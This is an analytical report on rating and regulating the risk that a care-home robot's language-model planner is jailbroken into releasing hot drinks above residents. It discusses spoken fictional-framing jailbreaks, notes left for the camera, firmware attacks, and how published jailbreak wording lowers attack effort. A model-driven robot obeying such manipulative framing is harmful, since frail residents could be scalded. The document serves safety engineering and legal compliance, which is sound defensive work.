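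Naming a responsible company may be more useful. Perlo and colleagues point to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which created the role of authorised self-driving entity. This entity, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, is legally liable while the car drives itself. They consider the role a helpful precedent for other autonomous machines, though it was probably easier to introduce for cars, which governments already regulated closely.

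For the care-home robot, the best candidate is the manufacturer of the complete machine. The model's developer can make the planner harder to fool, but only the robot's manufacturer decides what the planner's orders can make the arm do, and it has to carry out a risk assessment of the whole robot anyway. The developer should still have to tell the manufacturer how often the model fails under attack, because the manufacturer can't learn this from a contract that disclaims everything.

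That company's safety engineer could enter "hot drink released above a person" in the risk assessment as a hazardous event and name someone responsible for it. Mr Hale's game, the carer's lie, the note and the television cook would all be possible causes of the same event. The security engineer would have to find out how easily someone could cause it on purpose, but neither engineer could remove the entry by renaming the cause.

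## Rating the risk of a deliberate jailbreak

The manufacturer has to rate the entry "hot drink released above a person" before it can decide how much protection the entry needs. A safety engineer would use a method meant for accidents, and a security engineer would use one meant for attackers. The methods produce different kinds of number, so what the manufacturer calls the event also affects its rating.

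### From the elements of risk to a performance level

Under ISO 12100, the engineer rates severity, exposure, the likelihood of the hazardous event and the possibility of avoiding harm. For the care-home robot, exposure is how often someone sits within reach of a hot cup, the hazardous event is the gripper opening at the wrong moment, and the possibility of avoiding harm depends on whether the person underneath could get out of the way.

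If the protection depends on a control system, ISO 13849-1 turns these elements into a required performance level, from a to e. ISO offers its risk graph as guidance for setting that level, not as a complete risk assessment. The engineer makes three choices:

- Severity is S1 for slight, normally reversible injury, and S2 for serious, normally irreversible injury or death.
- Exposure is F1 if it is infrequent and short, and F2 if it is frequent or long.
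- Avoidance is P1 if it is possible under specific conditions, and P2 if it is scarcely possible.

Certifico's *10 steps to performance level* shows the eight possible results:

| | F1, P1 | F1, P2 | F2, P1 | F2, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | a | b | b | c |
| S2 | c | d | d | e |

The risk graph has no separate branch for the likelihood of the hazardous event. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains that an engineer who can show that this likelihood is low, for example with reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines, may reduce the required performance level by one step, though not below level a.

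IFA's guide describes the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. According to IBF Solutions, that edition gives a presumption of conformity in the EU until 15 May 2027. The 2023 edition gives more guidance on choosing between P1 and P2. The engineer grades five factors A, B or C. Pilz's *Important functional safety standard re-drafted* (2023) mentions two of them, how fast the hazard develops and whether the person can escape.

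### A hot drink above a sleeping resident

The safety function to rate is the rule that the gripper may open only when the cup is resting on a surface. The engineer has to rate the risk as if this rule did not yet exist, but may count independent protection, such as a mechanical guard.

A splash on the hand usually heals, but a full cup of near-boiling tea could scar or even kill a frail person, so the severity is S2. For exposure, IFA gives the threshold for F2 as more than once every 15 minutes, even if a different person faces the hazard each time. If half of the robot's 200 orders a day are for hot drinks, it serves one about every ten minutes over a 16-hour day, so the exposure is F2.

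Avoidance is rated P2, because tea that falls 30 cm lands in about a quarter of a second and the resident is asleep. IFA advises engineers to consider only physical ways of avoiding the harm, since control components can fail. The manufacturer therefore can't justify P1 by arguing that the planner would normally refuse the order.

S2, F2 and P2 lead to PL e, which allows less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. In *Machine Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) arrives at PL d for an example circular saw that has to stop when someone opens its door. The tea robot needs a more reliable safeguard than the saw because the saw's operator can see the blade and has room to get away. If the manufacturer physically limited the temperature so that no drink could cause lasting injury, the severity would fall to S1 and the required level to PL c.

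The manufacturer could also try to get from e to d by arguing that the event is unlikely. That might hold for accidents alone, if the planner makes this error only once in a million orders. The argument is weaker if the manufacturer expects residents to act out a Western, and it fails if a carer is malicious.

This choice is easier to see in IEC 62061, the alternative standard for machine safety functions. The engineer scores exposure, likelihood of the event and avoidance from 1 to 5 and adds the scores. The tea scores 5 for exposure and 5 for avoidance. If the engineer rates the injury's severity 3 out of 4, the same as losing a finger, Lundteigen's version of the standard's matrix requires safety integrity level (SIL) 2 for a total of 11 to 13 and SIL 3 for 14 or 15. Calling the event "possible", which scores 3, therefore gives SIL 2, while calling it "likely", which scores 4, gives SIL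 3. If the engineer expects the scald to be fatal, the result is SIL 3 in either case.

### Scoring what an attacker needs

ISO/SAE 21434 applies to road vehicles, but a robot manufacturer could borrow its scoring. In one of the standard's three example methods, the attack-potential approach, the analyst scores five things an attacker needs and adds up the points. More points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the values from the standard's annex:

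| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

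A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives a similar scale from ISO/IEC 18045, the IT security standard on which the vehicle method is based. It has the same values for elapsed time, except that work of up to six months scores 10 instead of 17. The difference doesn't affect the scores for the following two attacks on the care-home robot:

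| Factor | Visitor with a spoken jailbreak | Expert who alters the firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (minutes) | 4 (up to a month) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 6 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (visiting hours) | 0 (owns the same model) |
| Equipment | 0 (none) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 1 | 14 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium |

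The visitor uses wording that someone else has published. A carer or resident who did the same would score 0, because they are with the robot every day. Even a visitor who needed a week and some skill to find the wording would score only 5.

The expert buys a robot of the same model and looks for a flaw that the care home's robot shares. Breier and Hou likewise give 14 points for briefly disturbing a chip's power supply to get past a security check. If the expert instead had to open the care home's robot without anyone noticing, the window of opportunity would be rated difficult and the total would rise to 24, which means low feasibility.

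The analyst then combines feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. If the scald counts as a major impact, the standard's example matrix gives 4 for the spoken jailbreak and 3 for the firmware attack.

The result also depends on which of the standard's methods the manufacturer picks. Another method rates an attack only by its route: high over a network, medium from an adjacent network, low for local access and very low for physical access. Breier and Hou criticise this because every attack that needs physical access gets the same rating, however weak the product is. None of the four routes clearly describes speech. A manufacturer that treated standing beside the robot as physical access would rate the visitor's jailbreak as very low, and the risk value would fall from 4 to 1.

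Depending on how the manufacturer classifies the same cup of tea, it could write down any of the following:

| Classification | Rating |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse, such as Mr Hale's game | PL e for the gripper rule |
| Planner error that the manufacturer considers unlikely | PL d for the gripper rule |
| Attack by speech | High feasibility, risk value 4 |
| Attack on the firmware | Medium feasibility, risk value 3 |
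| Deliberate abuse that neither team accepts | None |

An engineer can build a gripper rule to performance level (PL) e, but a risk value of 4 only indicates that the manufacturer should take some action. There is no formula for converting one kind of rating into the other, and Malm and colleagues report that safety integrity levels do not correlate with the security levels of IEC 62443.

### Can a deliberate act have a probability?

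The risk from wear can be rated by frequency because the next thousand grippers will probably fail about as often as the last thousand. Human error is less regular, but a tired carer doesn't time mistakes to do the most harm. Someone who wants to scald a resident can wait until the staff change shifts. Malm, Ahonen and Välisalo (2018), in *Risk assessment of machinery system with respect to safety and cyber-security*, argue that a weakness may be unlikely to cause trouble by chance, but that this probability is "meaningless" once someone exploits the weakness deliberately.

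Attackers can also share what works. If each of 1,000 robots made the one-in-a-million error independently, there would be a spill about every five days, usually in a different care home. If the error instead required a particular wording, there might be no spills for a year and then dozens in a weekend after someone posted that wording online.

Security engineers do use likelihood, though. IEC 62443 defines risk partly as the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability. Malm and colleagues explain in their 2024 comparison of safety and security that this likelihood expresses uncertainty about an attack. It is small if the system has no weakness to exploit, or if potential attackers lack the resources, knowledge or motivation. In their 2018 report, Malm and colleagues accept that records of past attacks could help with the estimate. Outside engineering, insurers set premiums for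 arson and theft, and crime statisticians publish burglary rates, even though these crimes are deliberate.

This reply shows that "meaningless" is too strong. But burglary rates are useful because burglaries are common and their methods change slowly. No comparable record exists of people persuading care robots to hurt someone. An insurer that covers 10,000 care homes might one day be able to estimate how many will have a malicious visitor in a given year. The manufacturer also needs to know how likely its robot is to comply with that visitor, and this can change from almost never to almost always as soon as somebody finds wording that works.

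The rarity of malicious visitors would therefore be a poor reason to lower the gripper rule from PL e to PL d. A sensible policy would allow that reduction only if no attack that leads to the same event has been rated highly feasible by the security engineer. The draft of EN 50742 is similarly cautious, since it leaves the likelihood of being a target out of its assessment.

### Intent and the published phrase

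The risk graph has no parameter for intent. This matters little for the tea, because ordinary use already leads to PL e, but it matters more for hazards that people rarely encounter. Suppose the robot also takes a bread knife to the dining room once a day. The severity is S2, exposure is F1, and avoidance is P1 because an alert diner could back away from the slow arm, so the result is PL c.

A person who wants to hurt someone can order the knife repeatedly and send it to a resident who can't move. That would make exposure F2 and avoidance P2, which would give PL e, two levels higher. An engineer could choose F and P for the worst order, but IFA advises using average exposure.

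Attack potential accounts for an opponent, but it depends on the effort an attack takes staying roughly the same. If the manufacturer improves the planner so much that several experts need more than six months to find a jailbreak, the attack scores 19 for time, 8 for expertise and 1 for access during visiting hours. The total is 28, so its feasibility is very low. One of the experts then posts the jailbreak online. The next visitor can read it from a phone, so the attack now scores 1, although the robot has not changed.

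Publication also makes hardware attacks easier, though usually not to this extent. Breier and Hou give the example of using an electromagnetic pulse to get past a check on a software update. Once someone has published the procedure, the attack's rating falls from 27 points to 11, which raises its feasibility from very low to high. The next attacker still needs an expert's skill, specialised equipment and up to a week, whereas someone who repeats a published jailbreak sentence needs almost nothing.

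Breier and Hou propose rating the follower, someone who repeats a known attack, unless there is evidence that each product needs fresh work. They would also give no credit for a product's resistance until the manufacturer has suitable evidence of it. Smart-card evaluators already score discovering an attack separately from using it later, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction.

Applied to planners, these rules would rate nearly every spoken jailbreak as highly feasible, because a sentence that works on one robot will probably work on others with the same model and standing instructions. The drawback is that a manufacturer would get little credit for making its planner harder to fool. It could still get credit for the gripper rule, which works the same way even after a jailbreak has been published.

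The score also doesn't show whether an attacker needs the robot. Breier and Hou have a test that could help, although they designed it to compare attacks on the same product. One attack "dominates" another if it can cause all the same harm and doesn't need more of any of the five factors. Pouring the tea by hand dominates the visitor's jailbreak in the lounge, but not the note left in the kitchen or the intruder's login from the car park. A manufacturer with a limited budget has good reason to deal with the note and the login first, even though the intruder's attack probably scores higher than the visitor's.

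## What European Union law requires of manufacturers

A manufacturer can choose how to rate a jailbreak, but it may sell the care-home robot in the European Union only if the robot meets EU legal requirements. The Machinery Regulation covers the design of the whole robot, the AI Act covers some of the AI inside it, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products. The Product Liability Directive helps determine who pays if someone is hurt.

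The most important EU law for robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Unlike the standards, the essential health and safety requirements in its Annex III are mandatory. The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment with much the same steps as in ISO 12100. The regulation's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is also nearly the same as the one in ISO 12100, and does not mention motive.

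### Corruption and malicious attempts

Point 1.1.9 of Annex III, headed "Protection against corruption", contains several requirements:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements. These must be "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption", as must hardware that gives access to critical software.
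- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, and be able to provide that information at any time.
- The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software or in that hardware, whether legitimate or not, and of changes to its software or configuration.

The Regulation does not define corruption, so it is unclear whether the term covers a visitor who gives the planner a harmful order without altering anything. The draft of EN 50742, the standard meant to fill in the details on this point, has the same difficulty.

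The rule on connections could apply differently if the planner runs on the manufacturer's servers. The servers are then a remote device that communicates with the robot, and a harmful plan sent over that connection leads to a hazardous situation even if nobody tampered with it. Read literally, point 1.1.9 therefore covers a jailbroken planner in a data centre more clearly than the same planner inside the robot, which legislators can hardly have intended.

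Point 1.2.1, on control systems, fits the visitor much better. It requires control systems to prevent hazardous situations. Where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, they must withstand intended and unintended external influences, "including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that create a hazardous situation.

Under this wording in point 1.2.1, an act can be both malicious and foreseeable, and the manufacturer still has to deal with it. Most of the standards keep these two ideas apart. The attempt does not have to involve a break-in or any change to the software. A visitor who persuades the robot to drop tea on a sleeping resident is, in the ordinary sense of the words, making a malicious attempt that leads to a hazardous situation. Because robot jailbreaks have already been published, it would be difficult to call the attempt unforeseeable.

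The European Union limits this duty to proportionate measures that protect the product's safety. The limit appears in a recital, part of the introduction that explains a law's purpose. The gripper rule seems proportionate, but making a second carer confirm every cup of tea probably does not.

### Is a permitted user a third party?

The Regulation does not define "third party" either. In ordinary legal usage, the term means someone outside a relationship, presumably here that between the manufacturer and its customer. The visitor qualifies, whether or not they have a guest badge, and so does the person who leaves a note for the robot's camera. Residents probably qualify too, because they live in the home but did not buy the robot.

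The carer with a grudge is a harder case because a manufacturer could argue that carers work for the customer and operate the robot on its behalf, so they are not third parties. It could add that point 1.2.1 has a separate provision on what people do wrong while operating a machine, which covers only "reasonably foreseeable human errors" and therefore not scalding someone on purpose.

One good reply is that the word "including" in the Machinery Regulation makes malicious third parties one example of an external influence, and a carer's spoken order is an external influence whatever the carer's motive. The manufacturer's best answer is that engineers have long taken "external influences" to mean things like damp, vibration and electrical interference. Another good reply is that the AI Act, adopted a year later, refers to "unauthorised third parties" in its article on cybersecurity. The Machinery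 Regulation does not include the word "unauthorised", which suggests that permission is not the test.

Whether carers are covered matters mainly for orders that only staff can give. A visitor could say almost anything that a carer could say, so a manufacturer that protects residents from visitors will usually have protected them from carers too. But if only carers may send the robot to the medicine cupboard, the manufacturer might have to plan for a malicious order involving tablets only if carers are covered.

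### Is the planner part of the control system?

Point 1.2.1 applies to control systems, another term the Regulation leaves undefined. It refers separately to the "safety-related parts of the control system", so the control system must include more than the parts that carry out safety functions. A planner that receives orders and decides what the arm does next seems to be part of the control system. By contrast, IEC TS 63074 and the draft of EN 50742 concentrate on the safety functions.

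A manufacturer would gain little by arguing that the planner is only an interface or that it stands in for a human operator. The motion controller is certainly part of the control system, so a harmful command from a planner outside that system would be an external influence on it.

The control system has to withstand the attempt, so the planner does not have to refuse every harmful order. If the planner accepts the visitor's story but the gripper stays shut, the robot has withstood the attempt. Where the state of the art makes an objective in Annex III unattainable, the manufacturer has to come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer could use this provision to excuse a language model that can still be fooled, but not to excuse leaving out a gripper rule that any competent engineer could build.

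Some provisions apply regardless of who gives the order. Point 1.2.1 requires particular attention to preventing any "piece held by the machinery" from falling. Read literally, this covers a cup released above someone's lap, though the drafters were probably thinking of a gripper that loses its hold. Point 1.1.2 requires a design that will "prevent abnormal use if such use would engender a risk", whatever the motive for that use.

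A stronger provision covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. If the manufacturer had defined the task narrowly, this would rule out standing in a fire exit or handing out knives. But it is unclear whether a language model counts as self-evolving if it changes only when the manufacturer sends an update. There is a stronger case for calling a planner self-evolving if it keeps notes on residents' preferences and acts on them later.

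### The Commission's guide and the attempt to delay the rules

The European Commission is preparing a guide to applying the Machinery Regulation. The first four draft chapters, dated 18 October 2026, were published the next day, and the Commission's expert group on machinery endorsed them on 5 November, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. One chapter covers point 1.1.9 and the parts of point 1.2.1 on malicious attempts and record-keeping. The guide is not legally binding, and its wording may still change. The editorial group has not fully agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions and is still finishing the notes on autonomous mobile machines, both of which are relevant to the manufacturer of a care-home robot.

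Harmonised standards were also slow to arrive. When the Machinery Expert Group (2026) met in April, the Commission was still preparing its first decision listing such standards under the Regulation. EN 50742 had only reached its final vote by October.

Industry had expected these delays. In September 2025 several associations issued a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). By January they were asking only for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions. The *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the machine-tool makers' association CECIMO, argues that the requirements are unclear and that manufacturers would have to comply twice, first with this Regulation and then with the Cyber Resilience Act in December 2027. It calls for both to start on the later date. The construction equipment association CECE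 told the Commission that small firms would suffer most and that Europe has too few cybersecurity experts. According to the European Union, about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized.

CECIMO's request covered point 1.1.9 and the record-keeping part of point 1.2.1, but not the part on malicious attempts. Even if the Commission had granted it in full, manufacturers would still have had to plan for the visitor from January 2027.

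The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay, arguing that the Cyber Resilience Act does not fully cover the same requirements and that postponing them would delay safety for people who work with connected machines. In CEN-CENELEC's *Don't Stop Me Now*, ETUC added that compliance could be delayed indefinitely if it had to wait for the Commission's guide. CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* reports that a few member states and a consumer association also opposed the industry's request, and that the Commission made no commitment.

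When legislators amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026, they left the date for both cybersecurity points unchanged, as the unions had wanted. *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, from the Spanish trade publication Interempresas, therefore tells factories that machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027 must identify their safety-related software and collect evidence of every intervention in it.

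Industry was right that the guidance would come late, since the first chapters were endorsed only eleven weeks before the rules apply. But waiting for EN 50742 would have done little to address jailbreaks, because its draft leaves out most spoken commands.

### What the AI Act still covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as using an AI system in a way that does not accord with its intended purpose, but which may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems. This is a little broader than the machinery definition. If another company's scheduling assistant sent the care-home robot a dangerous order, that could be misuse under the AI Act even if no human behaviour led to it.

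Providers of high-risk AI systems must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, their systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". Where appropriate, providers must guard against inputs designed to make the model fail. The quoted wording fits jailbreaks well, because a jailbreak can alter a model's output without altering its files. However, a manufacturer could argue that "unauthorised" excludes a carer or a visitor with a guest badge.

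Neither article applies directly to AI in machinery. Annex I of the AI Act lists other EU product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in Section A products must meet the Act's requirements directly, while most of those requirements apply to Section B products only through the products' own laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify digital rules, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, manufacturers should need one conformity assessment instead of two.

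In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, ETUC complains that the change delays AI safeguards for machinery until August 2028. This is only partly fair, since the same amendment delayed the high-risk rules for AI in Section A products until then too. The greater danger is that the Commission will miss the deadline or write weaker rules for machinery, which, unlike Section A products, has no finished text yet.

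The new requirements may never reach the care-home robot's planner anyway. AI in a machine is high-risk only if two conditions hold:

1. The AI is a safety component, or is itself the product. Since July, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or automation does not count, but AI whose failure would endanger health does. The planner probably meets this condition, because its failure can scald someone.
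2. The machine has to undergo conformity assessment by an independent body. The Machinery Regulation requires this for self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions. The care-home robot's safety functions run on a conventional controller, so its manufacturer can probably assess the robot itself.

A manufacturer that follows good practice and keeps the language model separate from the safety functions therefore also keeps the model out of the high-risk category, even if the planner can still cause harm that the safety functions don't prevent.

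Some of the AI Act applies regardless. The manufacturer must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, which for the most capable models include adversarial testing. That testing may find jailbreaks, but the Act does not require the developer to test the model in a robot doing a physical task, such as carrying a full cup.

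The July amendment also contains the clearest recognition in these laws that getting round an AI system's safeguards can be foreseeable misuse. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system not intended for this is exempt if its provider has adequate safeguards. In a recital, the European Union explains that these safeguards must take into account "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification". It lists refusal training and prompt guardrails among the possible measures, so such circumvention clearly includes jailbreaks.

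The recital concerns only those bans, so a robot manufacturer could argue that legislators knew how to include jailbreaks and chose not to for machinery. But it could no longer claim that deliberately getting round a model's refusals can never count as misuse.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements that connect to a device or network. The manufacturer's cybersecurity risk assessment must consider the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use. The manufacturer must also inform users of foreseeable misuse that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. A planner on remote servers counts as part of the robot if the manufacturer is responsible for its software and the robot needs it to perform one of its functions.

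The Act's definitions fit a malicious spoken order surprisingly well. A vulnerability is a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The Act takes its definition of a cyber threat from an earlier EU law, and that definition covers any action that could adversely affect information systems, their users or "other persons", such as the sleeping resident.

A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the permission of the system's owner. The care home, which owns the robot, has given the carer permission to order drinks but not to exploit the planner's vulnerability to fictional framing, so having a user account does not obviously take the carer's act outside the definition. A manufacturer could reply that permission here means permission to access the system. The detailed requirements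 are more like IEC 62443. They deal largely with access control, data integrity and updates, and would help the manufacturer less with spoken instructions.

Under the Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Act's design requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

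### Who pays when someone is hurt

The new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent, and it counts software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and safety-related cybersecurity requirements. A recital extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Mr Hale's Western might count as such misuse, but the visitor's assault would not, because pouring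 scalding tea over someone is unreasonable in any circumstances.

The visitor's intent still does not give the manufacturer a defence. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability may not be reduced because a third party's act also helped to cause the harm. The recital gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability that makes a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The resident still has to show that the robot was defective. If Mr Hale's prank spills coffee on him, a court may reduce his compensation because he was at fault, but it may not reduce his neighbour's because of his fault.

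The Directive also strengthens the Machinery Regulation. If the resident shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that the robot was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. A manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue for jailbreaks. The manufacturer also cannot use a contract with the model's developer to limit what it owes the resident.

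### A robot sold in February 2027

Suppose the manufacturer sells the care-home robot in February 2027 and is still selling the same model in September 2028. The four laws treat the two robots differently:

| Law | Robot sold in February 2027 | Robot sold in September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies, including points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 | Applies, with new requirements for high-risk AI if the Commission is on time |
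| AI Act | High-risk requirements do not apply directly; the duty to disclose the AI does | The same |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties only, unless a substantial modification follows after 11 December 2027 | Applies in full |
| Product Liability Directive | Applies through national law | The same |

Before the February sale, the manufacturer carries out its risk assessment, prepares the technical documentation, declares that the robot conforms and attaches the CE marking. The assessment should include a malicious third party who talks to the robot. Without a harmonised standard on that point, the manufacturer itself has to show why the gripper rule is enough. Since residents will receive drinks from the robot as a service, the design also has to allow for people who know little about machines.

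In May the visitor tries the film-and-fiction approach in the lounge. If the gripper stays shut, the resident is unharmed, but the manufacturer may still have to report a vulnerability if the planner accepted the order. If the manufacturer left out the gripper rule and the resident is scalded, the manufacturer should probably send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident. The authority that supervises machinery can ask for the technical documentation. A risk assessment that never mentions malicious orders would be poor evidence of compliance with point 1.2.1 and would help the resident's legal case.

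The robot's own records may be less useful. The Machinery Regulation requires evidence of interventions in the software, and the robot must be able to keep a log of these interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years. The regulation does not clearly require the robot to record what the visitor said. A manufacturer that wanted to prove how the accident happened would have to record orders voluntarily and find a lawful way to do so in a building where people have private conversations.

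In 2028 the manufacturer replaces the planner's language model through an update. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the change may be one if it affects the robot's compliance with the security requirements, and the robot from February 2027 would then have to meet those requirements too. The manufacturer also remains liable for a defect its update introduces, so if the new model is easier to fool and the robot has no gripper rule, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the old model was safer on the day of sale.

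## Putting jailbreaks into an assurance case

No harmonised standard covers malicious speech, so the manufacturer of the care-home robot has to show for itself that its measures are enough, and show it again whenever an update might change that conclusion. It can do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe or secure in a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case.

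### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts with a claim, a statement that could be false, such as "the gripper cannot release a hot cup above a person". The author divides it into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test report or a design analysis, can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the small claims and the small claims to the large one.

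*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces safety cases to British rules of 1989 on major industrial hazards, which made chemical sites explain in writing how they controlled their risks. The arguments in a safety case are usually inductive, so true premises support the conclusion without proving it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. For example, the manufacturer might argue that the gripper rule holds whatever the planner orders, because it runs on a controller that the planner cannot reach. That argument is valid, but it stops being sound if a technician connects the planner to the controller to read fault codes, because the premise that the planner cannot reach the controller is then false.

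A good assurance case also records what could defeat it. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, write "challenge claims" against their own argument and then look for evidence that the challenges are true. If the claim is that the robot can tell when a cup is resting on a table, one challenge is that it mistakes a blanket over someone's knees for a tablecloth. An engineer looking for evidence of this would test the robot with blankets over people's knees, since testing more tables would not reveal the mistake.

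### How UL 4600 uses a safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, specifies what a safety case has to address but not how to design the product. The third and current edition, from March 2023, added self-driving lorries and still covers "other products that operate without human supervision", according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The scope clause in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) refers only to vehicles, so it is unclear whether the standard covers a tea-carrying robot. The standard is voluntary, so the robot's manufacturer can follow it either way.

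The core of UL 4600 is a long list of numbered clauses with more detailed prompts, which range from mandatory to recommended and include known pitfalls. The lists are not exhaustive, and the standard leaves it to designers to add whatever else matters for their product. Those additions are important for jailbreaks, because this edition came out before anyone had published a jailbreak of a commercial robot.

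UL 4600 covers more deliberate acts than ISO 21448, which excludes feature abuse. The scope of UL 4600 includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse" as well as physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. It leaves out most details of information security, but it requires a Security Plan and includes some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. The carer who lies to the planner fits "abuse" well, and the intruder with a stolen password belongs mainly in the Security Plan. A safety team could still argue that every jailbreak is an information security matter, but it would have to defend that view in an assurance case that must also cover abuse.

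UL 4600's definition of risk also helps. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, whereas UL 4600 defines risk by the probability and severity of a loss, whether or not anything malfunctions. A planner that works exactly as shipped can therefore be a source of risk under UL 4600. But the standard counts a product as "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, which gives whoever writes the case a lot of latitude.

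The standard also requires safety performance indicators, each of which attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the planner orders an unsafe release of a hot cup no more than once per 100,000 drinks. The gripper rule blocks and records each such order. If the recorded rate exceeds the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

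This is a leading indicator because it can give warning before an injury. The number of scalded residents is a lagging indicator, and UL 4600 does not allow a manufacturer to rely on those alone. Ratiu and colleagues stress that an indicator can refute a claim but cannot confirm it. A month with no unsafe orders may only mean that nobody malicious visited.

### ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two newer documents for road vehicles address some of the same issues. Neither applies to the care-home robot, but a manufacturer could borrow from them.

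| Document | What it offers | What it leaves open for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | A broad list of topics for a safety case, with misuse, abuse and indicators | Most of the detail on security |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | A layered safety case for automated driving, with clauses on monitoring and changes after release | How to classify a deliberate lie by a permitted user |
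| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Safety properties of AI in vehicles, including insufficient performance | What to do about an opponent who causes the poor performance |

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) replaced a technical report from 2020, and its foreword lists "connections to cybersecurity concerns" among the main changes. It has a clause on cybersecurity monitoring that relates to safety, and an annex on AI. ISO had already marked it for revision by December 2025. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI that performs poorly or malfunctions, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*. A planner jailbroken by a story about a Western has arguably performed poorly, so ISO/PAS 8800 could help to analyse that weakness, though not the attacker who exploits it.

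Manufacturers can combine UL 4600 and ISO 5083, which *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats as complementary. For the care-home robot, UL 4600 is the better starting point because it explicitly covers abuse.

### A separate security case

The manufacturer can address jailbreaks in a security case and have the safety case rely on it. Car manufacturers would find this familiar because ISO/SAE 21434 already requires them to produce a cybersecurity case.

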